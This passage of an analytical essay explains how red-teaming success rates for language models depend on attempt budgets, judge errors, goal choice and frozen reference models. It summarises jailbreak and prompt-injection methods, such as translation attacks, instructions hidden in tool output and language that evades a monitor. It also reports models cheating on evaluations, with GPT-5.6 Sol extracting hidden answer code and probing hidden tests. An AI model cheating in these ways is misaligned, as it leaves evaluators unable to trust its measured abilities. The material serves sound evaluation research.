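Nguyen and colleagues also showed that the budget can decide which attack looks better. On the Vicuna model, a method that rewrites requests reached 64% of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, while a method based on fictional scenarios reached 32% with one. When both could use up to five responses, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the fictional scenarios rose to 66%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting method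 from five to one. Two methods given the same number of responses may also differ in effort, because one may use far more computing power to prepare each prompt. The study was small, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary.

### How the judge changes the rate

Suppose the true success rate is α, and a judge accepts a share t of the real successes (the true positive rate) and a share f of the failures (the false positive rate). The expected reported rate is then tα + f(1 − α).

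Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear different. In their example, both models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures from one model, the measured rate is 60%. If it accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures from the other, the measured rate is 46%. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and they recommend checking its errors separately for each model and attack.

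Retries make false positives more likely. If a model never succeeds but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its answers at random, the judge will count about 63% of goals as reached after 100 attempts at each. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers decide what is harmful (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the program that judged the responses.

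To measure the effect of the choice of judge, Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two Llama models with 520 requests and gave the resulting 2,080 responses to eight automated judges. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand and counted 48 successes. By the human labels, the success rates were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the automated judges gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of these 1,040 responses, nearly all of them labelled failures by the researcher, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed.

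A judge can also get the overall rate nearly right while misclassifying many individual responses. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 responses as successes, not far from the human total of 48, but only 13 responses were in both groups. The tool missed the other 35, often because it had no category for misinformation, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable than Llama 2, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark suggested the opposite, and the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

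The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Large differences between attacks remained despite these choices. The stronger attack's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the judge. Wan and colleagues caution that one person produced their human labels and that another annotator might disagree with some.

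For a null result, the successes a judge misses are more worrying than the failures it accepts. Llama Guard 3, another of the eight judges, missed only three of the 48 successes but wrongly accepted 20 failures. A tester could use a judge like this as a first filter and have a person read everything it accepts. In this experiment, that person would have read 65 of the 1,040 responses and seen 45 of the successes, whereas the moderation tool would have filtered out most of the successes.

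In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the judges in Garak, a widely used program that automatically runs attacks on a model. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 responses. They compared Garak's judges, most of which follow fixed rules such as looking for particular phrases, with a judge based on Grok 4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

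To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as an independent verifier. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's judges agreed with the verifier 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89% of the time, although the fixed rules did better in four categories. The verifier agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, so it is a reasonable but imperfect reference.

Erez and colleagues also estimate that uncertainty about the judge could move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They base this margin on how often the Grok judge and the verifier disagreed. The margin is close to a worst case, because false positives and false negatives cancel out in the total.

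Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, and found that the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave these attacks a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight methods. The Qwen3 judge, which also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing, gave them 2.7%, the lowest. When the researchers read 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

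A judge for a dangerous-capability evaluation must also decide whether the help would work. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that an annotator who can program can check a piece of code but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. Someone without training in chemistry would have the same problem judging a synthesis route.

### Refusals, failed runs and cheating

Some runs are hard to classify as successes or failures. If 100 runs produce 10 successes, 40 ordinary failures, 20 refusals and 30 software crashes, the success rate is 10% of all runs, 14% without the crashes, and 20% without the crashes or refusals. A safeguard test has to count the refusals, but METR's guidelines would treat them as spurious failures in a capability test. Leaving out crashes is reasonable if they happen at random, but not if they mostly happen on long, difficult tasks.

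Models can also reach the right answer without using the ability being tested. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI looks for this in its test records. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one in which o3 did. An automatic scorer would count these as successes, though they show skill at searching the web more than at hacking.

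Cheating had a much larger effect when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

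| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, but the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Each rule has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

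Better tasks would reduce the problem. When METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities to cheat. But GPT-5.6 Sol could still cheat often enough on the revised suite that its result depended on the scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks.

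## Whether a success rate can reveal search effort

Suppose the goals are suitable, everyone agrees on what counts as an attempt, the judge makes no mistakes and the model doesn't cheat. A team then reports a success rate of 2%. The rate may be low because the model is hard to attack or because the team is bad at attacking it, and a reader who has only the rate can't tell which.

### Two unknowns and one number

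Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let q be the quality of the search, meaning the chance that an attempt would succeed against a target with no resistance. Let v be the target's vulnerability, meaning the share of those otherwise successful attempts that get through. In a capability test with the safeguards off, v is the share of well-made attempts in which the model manages the task. The success rate per attempt is then

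p = q × v

A 2% success rate could come from a fairly good team attacking a resistant target (q = 0.2, v = 0.1) or a poor team attacking a target with no resistance (q = 0.02, v = 1). The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model, because a perfect attacker (q = 1) would succeed in 10% of attempts against the first target and in every attempt against the second.

More attempts of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the product, but both explanations still fit it as well as before. With 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. With 2,000 successes in 100,000 attempts, it narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%.

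Even the product may be less certain than the number of attempts suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and prompts in the same family tend to give similar results. If 1,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry about as much information as 290 independent prompts.

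The success rate does set a minimum for q and v. Neither can be greater than 1, so each must be at least as large as p. If the rate is 60%, both are between 60% and 100%, but if it is 2%, they could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

Multiplying q by v is only one way to model how they combine. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), for example, models attack success as a function of the capability gap between attacker and target, and many different pairs have the same gap. Kaur treats a harm rate as a property of the model and the test together, without separating it into q and v.

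A defender who sees an attack faces a related problem in working out what sort of attacker produced it. *SHERLOC* (2026) proves that attackers with different objectives and capabilities may produce the same attack, so the defender can narrow the possibilities to a set but generally can't identify a single attacker. Testers likewise need information from outside the evaluation to separate q from v, such as the results of the same search on a model known to have the capability.

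### How a more thorough search can lower the rate

So far every goal has been equally hard. In practice, goals differ in difficulty, and a team chooses which ones to try. Suppose an evaluation has 100 goals. Ten are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and 90 are hard, with a 1% chance.

One team tries each of the 10 easy goals once and stops. It can expect 5 successes, a rate of 50%. Another team tries all 100 goals once. It can expect 5 successes from the easy goals and 0.9 from the 90 hard ones, a rate of 5.9%. The second team searches more and probably finds more, but its success rate is less than an eighth of the first team's.

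| Search | Attempts | Expected successes | Success rate | Expected goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each easy goal | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| One attempt at every goal | 100 | 5.9 | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| Ten attempts at every goal | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% | About 18.6 |

The third team in the table makes ten times as many attempts as the second and can expect to reach about three times as many goals, but the two have the same success rate.

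If all 100 goals are in the denominator, the teams' break rates are 5%, 5.9% and 18.6%, which puts the teams in the right order. But if the first team counts only the goals it tried, its break rate is 50%. A reader therefore needs to know how many goals the team left out and why.

It is also hard to tell from a high success rate whether a team is skilled at spotting weak points or just avoids hard goals. A developer who wanted a low rate could add hopeless attempts, which would make the search look large and the model look safe.

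### The economists' outcome test

Economists have a long-standing method for inferring the standard behind decisions from their results. Gary Becker proposed this "outcome test" to detect discrimination in lending, as Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Becker argued that if a bank holds everyone to the same standard, minority borrowers should repay their loans as often as white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

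Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, developed a similar test for police who search cars for drugs. The evidence is the hit rate, which is the share of searches that find something. A later paper, Persico and Todd's *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (2004), sets out a more general version of the model:

1. An officer's expected gain from a search is the chance of a find times the value of the find, minus the cost of searching. The officer searches only if the gain covers the cost.
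2. Drivers respond to the police. If officers search one group more often, fewer people in that group carry contraband.
3. Unbiased officers go where the hit rate is higher, which brings it down, so the groups end up with equal hit rates.
4. Officers who are biased against a group get extra satisfaction from catching its members. They keep searching that group after its hit rate has fallen below the other group's.

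In this model, a lower hit rate means that police set a lower bar for searching. Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,582 searches in Maryland. Police found drugs in 34% of their searches of Black drivers and 32% of their searches of white drivers, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, but this was based on only 97 searches. In Wichita, Black drivers made up 21% of stops, while Black people made up 11.4% of the population. Persico and Todd found no significant difference in hit rates between racial and ethnic groups there, and concluded that the police were trying to maximise successful searches, not acting on racial bias.

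In AI testing, the bar would be the lowest chance of success at which a team still thinks an attempt is worth making. A low success rate would then suggest a low bar and a thorough search, as with the team that tried all 100 goals. Many readers would instead suspect that the team had not searched well.

The outcome test is only a loose analogy for AI evaluations. In the model behind the test, hit rates become equal because drivers can stop carrying drugs when the police search them more. A fixed AI model does not become harder to attack on one goal because testers concentrate on that goal. The developer might fix the weakness, but that would change the difficulty of the evaluation.

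### Average and marginal hit rates

The outcome test has a well-known weakness even for police searches. The officer's standard determines the marginal search, which is the least promising one the officer would still carry out, but the hit rate is an average over all searches. Persico and Todd avoid this problem by assuming that officers can't tell which drivers within a group are more likely to be carrying contraband, so the marginal driver in the group looks the same as the average one.

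If officers can tell which drivers are likely to be carrying contraband, the average success rate of their searches may be badly misleading. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone whose chance is at least 10% will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against Black drivers, although the officers applied the same standard to everyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

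The test can also miss discrimination that exists. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes that two groups may have the same hit rate even though police search one of them on less evidence. Similarly, two teams of AI testers can have the same success rate even though one searches less. If each of the 100 goals had a 5.9% chance of success, a team that stopped after ten attempts would expect a 5.9% success rate, the same as the team in the earlier example that tried every goal.

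Knowing how much searching took place does not solve the problem either. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search 71% of the red drivers they stop and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers the figures are 64% and 44%. These numbers would result if police searched red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband seemed to be above 30% and blue drivers whose chance seemed to be above 35%, which would mean bias against the red group. The same numbers would also result from thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which would mean bias against the blue group, if police can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones. An AI report that gives both the number of attempts and the success rate can be ambiguous in the same way.

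A hit rate may reveal little about the amount of searching. *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency* found that, across Texas highway patrol troopers, search rates were unrelated to the share of searches that turned up contraband. If every trooper started with the most suspicious drivers and worked down the same list, those who searched more should have had lower hit rates. The two rates may be unrelated because troopers differ in how well they rank drivers, just as red teams differ in how well they choose goals.

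Simoiu and colleagues propose a "threshold test" that estimates the officers' bar for searching and the drivers' risks together. They applied it to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. Many combinations of bar and risk could produce the same search and hit rates, so they also had to assume that each risk distribution follows a particular mathematical form and combines one effect for race with one for the department. A similar test might be possible for AI if many teams attacked many of the same models, but a single evaluation usually has one team and one model, which is far too little data.

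### When another hour is worth its cost

A team's own records can show the marginal return directly. Let F(h) be the expected number of findings after h hours, V the value of each finding and c the cost of an hour. The net benefit of the search is

V × F(h) − c × h

If new findings become steadily rarer, the expected value of the findings minus the cost of the search is largest when V × F′(h) = c, where F′(h) is the number of new findings per hour after h hours. The team should therefore stop when the expected value of another hour's findings equals the cost of that hour. Persico and Todd use the same condition for an officer deciding whether to search a car.

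Suppose a team costs $200 an hour and makes 20, 10 and 5 findings in successive blocks of 100 hours.

| Block | Cost | New findings | Cost per new finding | Average cost per finding so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 hours | $20,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Second 100 hours | $20,000 | 10 | $2,000 | $1,333 |
| Third 100 hours | $20,000 | 5 | $4,000 | $1,714 |

The last five findings cost $4,000 each, more than twice the average for the whole search. If a finding is worth $6,000, the third block was worth paying for. If the yield halves again, the fourth block will produce 2.5 findings at $8,000 each, so the team should not pay for it. If the yield keeps halving, a manager who watches only the average cost won't see it pass $6,000 until the twelfth block, when a new finding will cost about $2 million.

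An outsider can use the same records to estimate how much the team valued a finding. If the team chose to keep searching when findings cost $4,000 each, it presumably thought they were worth about that much. The marginal cost is therefore more informative than the success rate, but it is evidence of the team's willingness to search, not its skill. A weak team may reach $4,000 per finding early in its search because it finds things slowly.

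The inference also fails if someone other than the testers decided when to stop. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often have to share a single connection to the model with capped usage. They may run out of time or access while they are still finding plenty.

The rule treats all findings as equally valuable, which is rarely true of dangerous capabilities. The first proof that a model can carry out a catastrophic attack may be worth vastly more than the twentieth variation on a known jailbreak. If discovering a catastrophic capability before release is worth $100 million, another hour of searching at $200 is justified even if it has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of success. A team could therefore be right to continue long after ordinary findings have become rare.

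People may also disagree about the value of finding a danger. A developer bears the cost of a delayed release, but much of the benefit goes to the public, so the developer may stop searching sooner than the public would want. Similarly, in the published version of Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), the conclusion about police bias depends on which kinds of drug seizure the police value.

Another assumption is that the recent yield predicts the next hour's yield. That may hold while the team keeps using the same methods, but a new method can raise the yield again. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2 jumped when testers gave it a new scaffold. A team using the old scaffold might have seen its yield fall and concluded that there was little left to find. Its records could show that it had nearly exhausted its own approach, but they couldn't rule out that a different approach would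 find more.

If a search finds nothing, the team can't calculate the effort per finding. It then has to rely on an estimate of what remains undiscovered and a judgement about which methods it has yet to try.

### Comparing searches on the same target

The problem is easier when two searches face the same target with the same goals and judge, because the vulnerability v is then the same for both. If their success rates are q₁v and q₂v, the ratio of those rates is q₁/q₂, so we can tell which search did better without knowing v.

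*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, run at Microsoft. The searches were for bad answers from AI meeting assistants, not dangerous capabilities, but the method would work for either. Each search consisted of questions about a meeting transcript. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, and an answer counted as a finding if either score was 3 or lower.

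In the full search, a planning program reviewed the results of earlier questions and decided what kind of reasoning to test next. A second version chose at random. Khairy and colleagues ran both with the same five transcripts, the same judge and a budget of 200 questions per transcript, and repeated the experiment three times. The full search had a finding rate of 7.1% (roughly 14 findings per 200 questions), against 2.9% (roughly 6) for the random version. It also did better on every transcript. This is good evidence that the planner improved the search.

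The ratio measures only the relative quality of the searches. The full search was about two and a half times as productive, but it might have found most of the assistant's weaknesses or very few of them.

The ranking can also depend on how one measures the budget. Both versions used about 30 million tokens per run, but the full search took 34.5 minutes on average and the random one took 14.6. They made almost the same number of findings per minute. A third version, which wrote all 200 questions at once without learning from the answers, had a finding rate of 4.5% but finished in about six minutes. It made over three times as many findings per minute as the full search, although they tended to be milder. It might not keep up this pace with more time, because later batches might repeat earlier questions. Still, an attacker with a deadline might rank the three methods differently from one with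 a limited number of questions.

A manager who compared the full search with the random one after the first round might have dropped the better method. In that round of ten questions, both averaged less than one finding. The gap grew as the planner learned, and by the fifteenth round the full search had made 3.5 times as many findings as the random one. The planner's learning also complicates the stopping rule, because a search that is still learning may become more productive before its returns start to fall.

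The comparison would not be valid if the judge changed. In a further version, Khairy and colleagues had the judge score only faithfulness, and the finding rate fell to 5.2%. They explain that this judge missed answers that were accurate but left out important information. A reader who saw only 7.1% and 5.2% might attribute the difference to better searching, though much of it may have come from what the judge counted.

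Changing the target model affects the finding rate even more. Across 20 transcripts, the full search had a finding rate of 5.2% on GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% on GPT-4.1 and 15.3% on GPT-4.1-mini. If the random search had been worse by the same factor on GPT-4.1-mini as in the earlier comparison, its rate there would have been about 6%, which is higher than the full search's rate on the stronger GPT-5.2-chat. The rate also varied with the transcripts. GPT-5.2-chat gave bad answers to 7.0% of the questions about product design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions.

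Even a fair comparison needs enough successes to be reliable. Suppose both rates in the Microsoft experiment had been ten times lower, at 0.71% and 0.29%. With 200 attempts each, the two searches would average about 1.4 and 0.6 successes, and the worse one would match or beat the better one about two times in five.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, had this problem. One of its defences let through only 1% of attacked prompts. The researchers repeated the test to see whether the same prompts got through each time, and their three estimates of this consistency were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. With so few successes, the estimates could not show whether the defence had consistent weak points. The researchers recommend a small trial run first, to check that the attack sometimes succeeds on the undefended target. Testers comparing two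 red teams could do the same, or choose easier goals that both teams will sometimes achieve, but a team that is better at easy goals may not be better at the hard ones that matter most.

### Reading a high, a low or a zero rate

If the judge is right, a high success rate shows that the target is vulnerable and that the search was good enough to exploit it on the goals the team tried. At 60%, q and v must both be at least 0.6. A high rate may be all a developer needs to know before adding safeguards. It doesn't show that the team searched widely, because the team may have tried only a few easy goals. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses found may leave others in place.

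A low success rate shows that the goal is reachable, which may be serious if an attacker can easily retry, but it reveals almost nothing about how hard the team searched. A rate of 2% may come from a strong team on a hard target, a weak team on an easy one, or a thorough team that moved on to hard goals after the easy ones. To tell which, a reader would need to know which goals the team tried and how often it succeeded at each. Results from another search on the same target would also help.

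A zero success rate gives an upper bound on the product of q and v, but no lower bound on either. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to attempts like those the team made, so it doesn't limit what a better team might achieve.

Finding no harmful answers can be strong evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would fail often, but almost no evidence if it would fail rarely. Kaur compares pairs of possible harm rates, one twice as high as the other. Getting no harmful answers in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as it is if the rate is 0.1%.

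Kaur applies the same reasoning to whole campaigns. Suppose a red team would succeed in 90% of campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model, so a failure is quite reassuring. If the team would instead succeed in 85% of campaigns against the acceptable model, a failure is only one and a half times as likely with that model, so it is much less reassuring, even though the team's success rate against the dangerous model is still 90%. Kaur adds that a campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different person or random seed, without using anything from the first.

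## Separating changes in effort from changes in difficulty

Suppose one red team reaches 20% of its goals on a model, and a year later another team reaches 10% on the model's successor. The safeguards could have improved, as the developer may claim, but the second team could also have searched less well or picked harder goals. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which happened. To separate these explanations, testers have to keep some part of the evaluation the same each time.

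### How difficulty moves

Difficulty can change between evaluations or during one. The same change can also move the success rates of a safeguard test and a capability test in opposite directions.

| What changes | Success rate in a safeguard test | Success rate in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains against earlier findings | Falls | Changes little if the safeguards are off |
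| The developer adds safeguards | Falls | Falls if testers can't switch them off |
| Testers move on to harder goals | Falls | Falls |
| Tasks or attacks leak | Falls if the developer trains on them, rises if attackers copy them | Rises |
| Public tasks saturate | Sticks near 0% | Sticks near 100% |
| A stronger model faces the same testers | Usually falls | Rises |

Developers routinely train their models against problems found in earlier tests. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI's red team shares the problems it finds with the companies, which then try to fix them. A team that repeats its old methods will do worse next time, but the fix may be narrow. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a range of malicious requests) for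 cyber requests in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI mitigated the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

Safeguards may also change after the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated its safety system several times after the AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken it, and that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards haven't kept up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

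Testers can also change the difficulty themselves. When they finish the easy goals and move on to hard ones, their results get worse from week to week even if neither the team nor the model has changed.

Saturated benchmarks hide improvements, because a better model or a better search can hardly raise scores that are already near 100%. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin says its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Prompt injection tests had the opposite problem, with success rates stuck near 0%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by mid-2025, fixed, pre-written attacks no longer worked on new frontier models. Later that year, the success rate against twelve defences rose from nearly 0% to over 90% because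 researchers used attacks that adapt to the target.

### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* provides the most detailed evidence that stronger models resist the same attackers better. The researchers used 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families as attackers, after removing their safety training so that none would refuse to take part. The 29 targets included models from these families and closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which made over 600 attacker-target pairs.

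The attackers used up to four methods, with about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded, so their "attack success rate" is a break rate. For each pair, they kept the best method's result.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. To compare scores, they converted them to log-odds. The log-odds of a proportion p are

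logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

logit(success rate) = k × δ + b

The slope k is how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal capability. On an ordinary percentage scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Success is near 0% when the attacker is much weaker than the target, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off near 100% when the attacker is much stronger.

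The median line, which excludes four unusual targets, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It therefore predicts that an attacker with the same MMLU-Pro score as its target will succeed on about 31% of requests. If the attacker stays at 60% on MMLU-Pro while the target improves from 60% to 80%, the predicted success rate falls to about 8%. If the attacker also improves to 80%, the predicted rate returns to about 31%.

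The fit varies by target. On the log-odds scale, the gap accounts for 41% to 81% of the variation in success. On the percentage scale, the figure is 82% for some Qwen2.5 targets but only about 30% for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker was weaker than these closed models, so the data cover only one end of the curve.

The four unusual targets are early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their exam scores would suggest. The researchers suspect that the three Llama 2 models refused too readily and that Llama 3 8B had been trained against attacks. Later Llama models fit the trend again. A developer can evidently make a model much harder to break without making it more capable.

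Every attacker also did substantially better on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, than on the main set, although more capable attackers still tended to do best. If two evaluations use different request sets, the difference in their results could therefore look like a large change in either the team or the model.

The researchers used their curve to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They represented a human as an attacker scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, but an exam score is a rough guide to skill at attacking models. Unlike people, their automated attackers also didn't carry discoveries from one request to the next, and a weak model trained specifically to attack might do much better than its score suggests. Later evidence is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues report that human attacks from a public competition succeed less than 1%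 of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found almost no relationship between capability and robustness when it compared models from six providers. Scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. This is compatible with the finding of the capability-gap study, because that study gave every target the same safety instructions and fitted each target separately, whereas AISI compared models whose developers had put very different amounts of effort into defence. Capability is therefore a poor guide to differences in difficulty between models from different companies.

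The closest thing to a later replication is an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, though it concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. They had four Gemini models attack seven targets in 100 simulated tasks. An attack succeeded if an instruction hidden in a tool's output made the target take an unrelated action. Within 150 attempts per task, the weakest attacker succeeded in 58% of tasks on average and the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, in 77%.

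This supports the finding that stronger models are better attackers. The evidence is less clear on whether they are also harder to attack. Within the Gemini family, the most capable target was by far the hardest to attack, but attacks on the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in over 90% of tasks for every attacker, even though these models do well on capability benchmarks. Kurakin and colleagues didn't fit a curve, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the sigmoid.

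### Testing both teams on a frozen model

One remedy is to keep an old model exactly as it was and have each new team attack it as well as the new model. The calculation assumes that

log-odds of success = effort − difficulty

The equation has the same purpose as multiplying search quality by vulnerability, but its predictions can never exceed 100%.

In the opening example, team 1 reached 20% of its goals on model A, and team 2 reached 10% on model B. The log-odds fell by 0.81, from −1.39 to −2.20. If team 2 also attacks the frozen model A, comparing the two teams on A gives the change in effort, and comparing team 2's results on A and B gives the change in difficulty.

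| Team 2's result on frozen model A | Change in effort | Change in difficulty | Explanation for the fall from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.54 | +1.35 | Team 2 searched better, but B is much harder |
| 20% | 0 | +0.81 | B is harder, and the teams are equal |
| 10% | −0.81 | 0 | Team 2 searched less well, and B is no harder |

In the first row, the better search multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7, and the harder target divided them by about 3.9. A developer who claimed credit for the fall in the last row would be wrong, because team 1 would presumably still reach 20% on B.

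These estimates need a lot of data. If each rate comes from 100 independent goals, the 95% interval for the first row's change in effort runs from about −0.1 to 1.2, so the teams might be equally good. The interval for difficulty, from 0.6 to 2.1, does show that B is harder. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated attacks on one unchanging target, recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of attacker and target. With only 30, the interval for effort would widen to between −0.6 and 1.7. The study also recommends recording failures caused by an overloaded AI provider separately from the model's own failures, since counting them together would make the attacker look weaker than it is.

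Kurakin and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the method. A tester could have first seen Gemini 3.8 Flash succeed in 89% of tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash, and later seen a stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeed in 66% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon succeeded in 97% of tasks against 3.6 Flash, the frozen model, so effort rose by 1.39 and difficulty by 2.81 in log-odds. The first attacker should then succeed in about 33% of tasks against the newer target. In the experiment, it succeeded in 27%.

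That agreement is encouraging but partly luck. Elsewhere in the same paper, the first attacker's rate against Gemini 3.6 Flash is 83% instead of 89%, which would change the prediction to 23%. When nearly every attack on the reference model succeeds, there are too few failures for a precise comparison. A reference model that resists every attack is no more useful. Against Gemini 4 Argon, for example, the three weaker attackers failed every task within 150 attempts, so their results couldn't show which was best. A good reference model is one against which both teams succeed and fail fairly often.

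### What can go wrong with a frozen model

The calculation assumes that no attack is specific to one model. If team 2 spent months studying B's quirks, it may do poorly on A, which would make the estimates of both effort and difficulty too low. This is a realistic worry because the capability-gap researchers note that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacking a model directly and reusing an attack built on another model as different test conditions. Team 2 should therefore run a new search on each model, with the same budget for both.

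It also assumes that team 2 has no prior knowledge of A's flaws, but people may have published jailbreaks for A by the second evaluation. If team 2 scores 30% on A but would have scored 20% without those jailbreaks, the true change in effort is zero and the true increase in difficulty is 0.81, not 1.35. An open-weight model is easy to store, but anyone can practise on it. A closed model is easier to keep away from attackers, but only its developer can keep it running unchanged, along with its filters and hidden instructions. Evaluators could avoid the problem of prior knowledge by using a model with a flaw planted for the test, since nobody would have seen it before.

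Finally, the judge, the goals and the number of attempts per goal have to stay the same. If the judge has to change, testers who saved the responses from the first evaluation can have the new judge rescore them.

Evaluators can also freeze the attacker and run it on both models, which measures the change in difficulty directly. *GPT-Red* (2026) includes an experiment with a frozen attacker, although its purpose was to measure how success rises with more attempts. But developers can learn to stop an attacker that never changes without stopping new ones.

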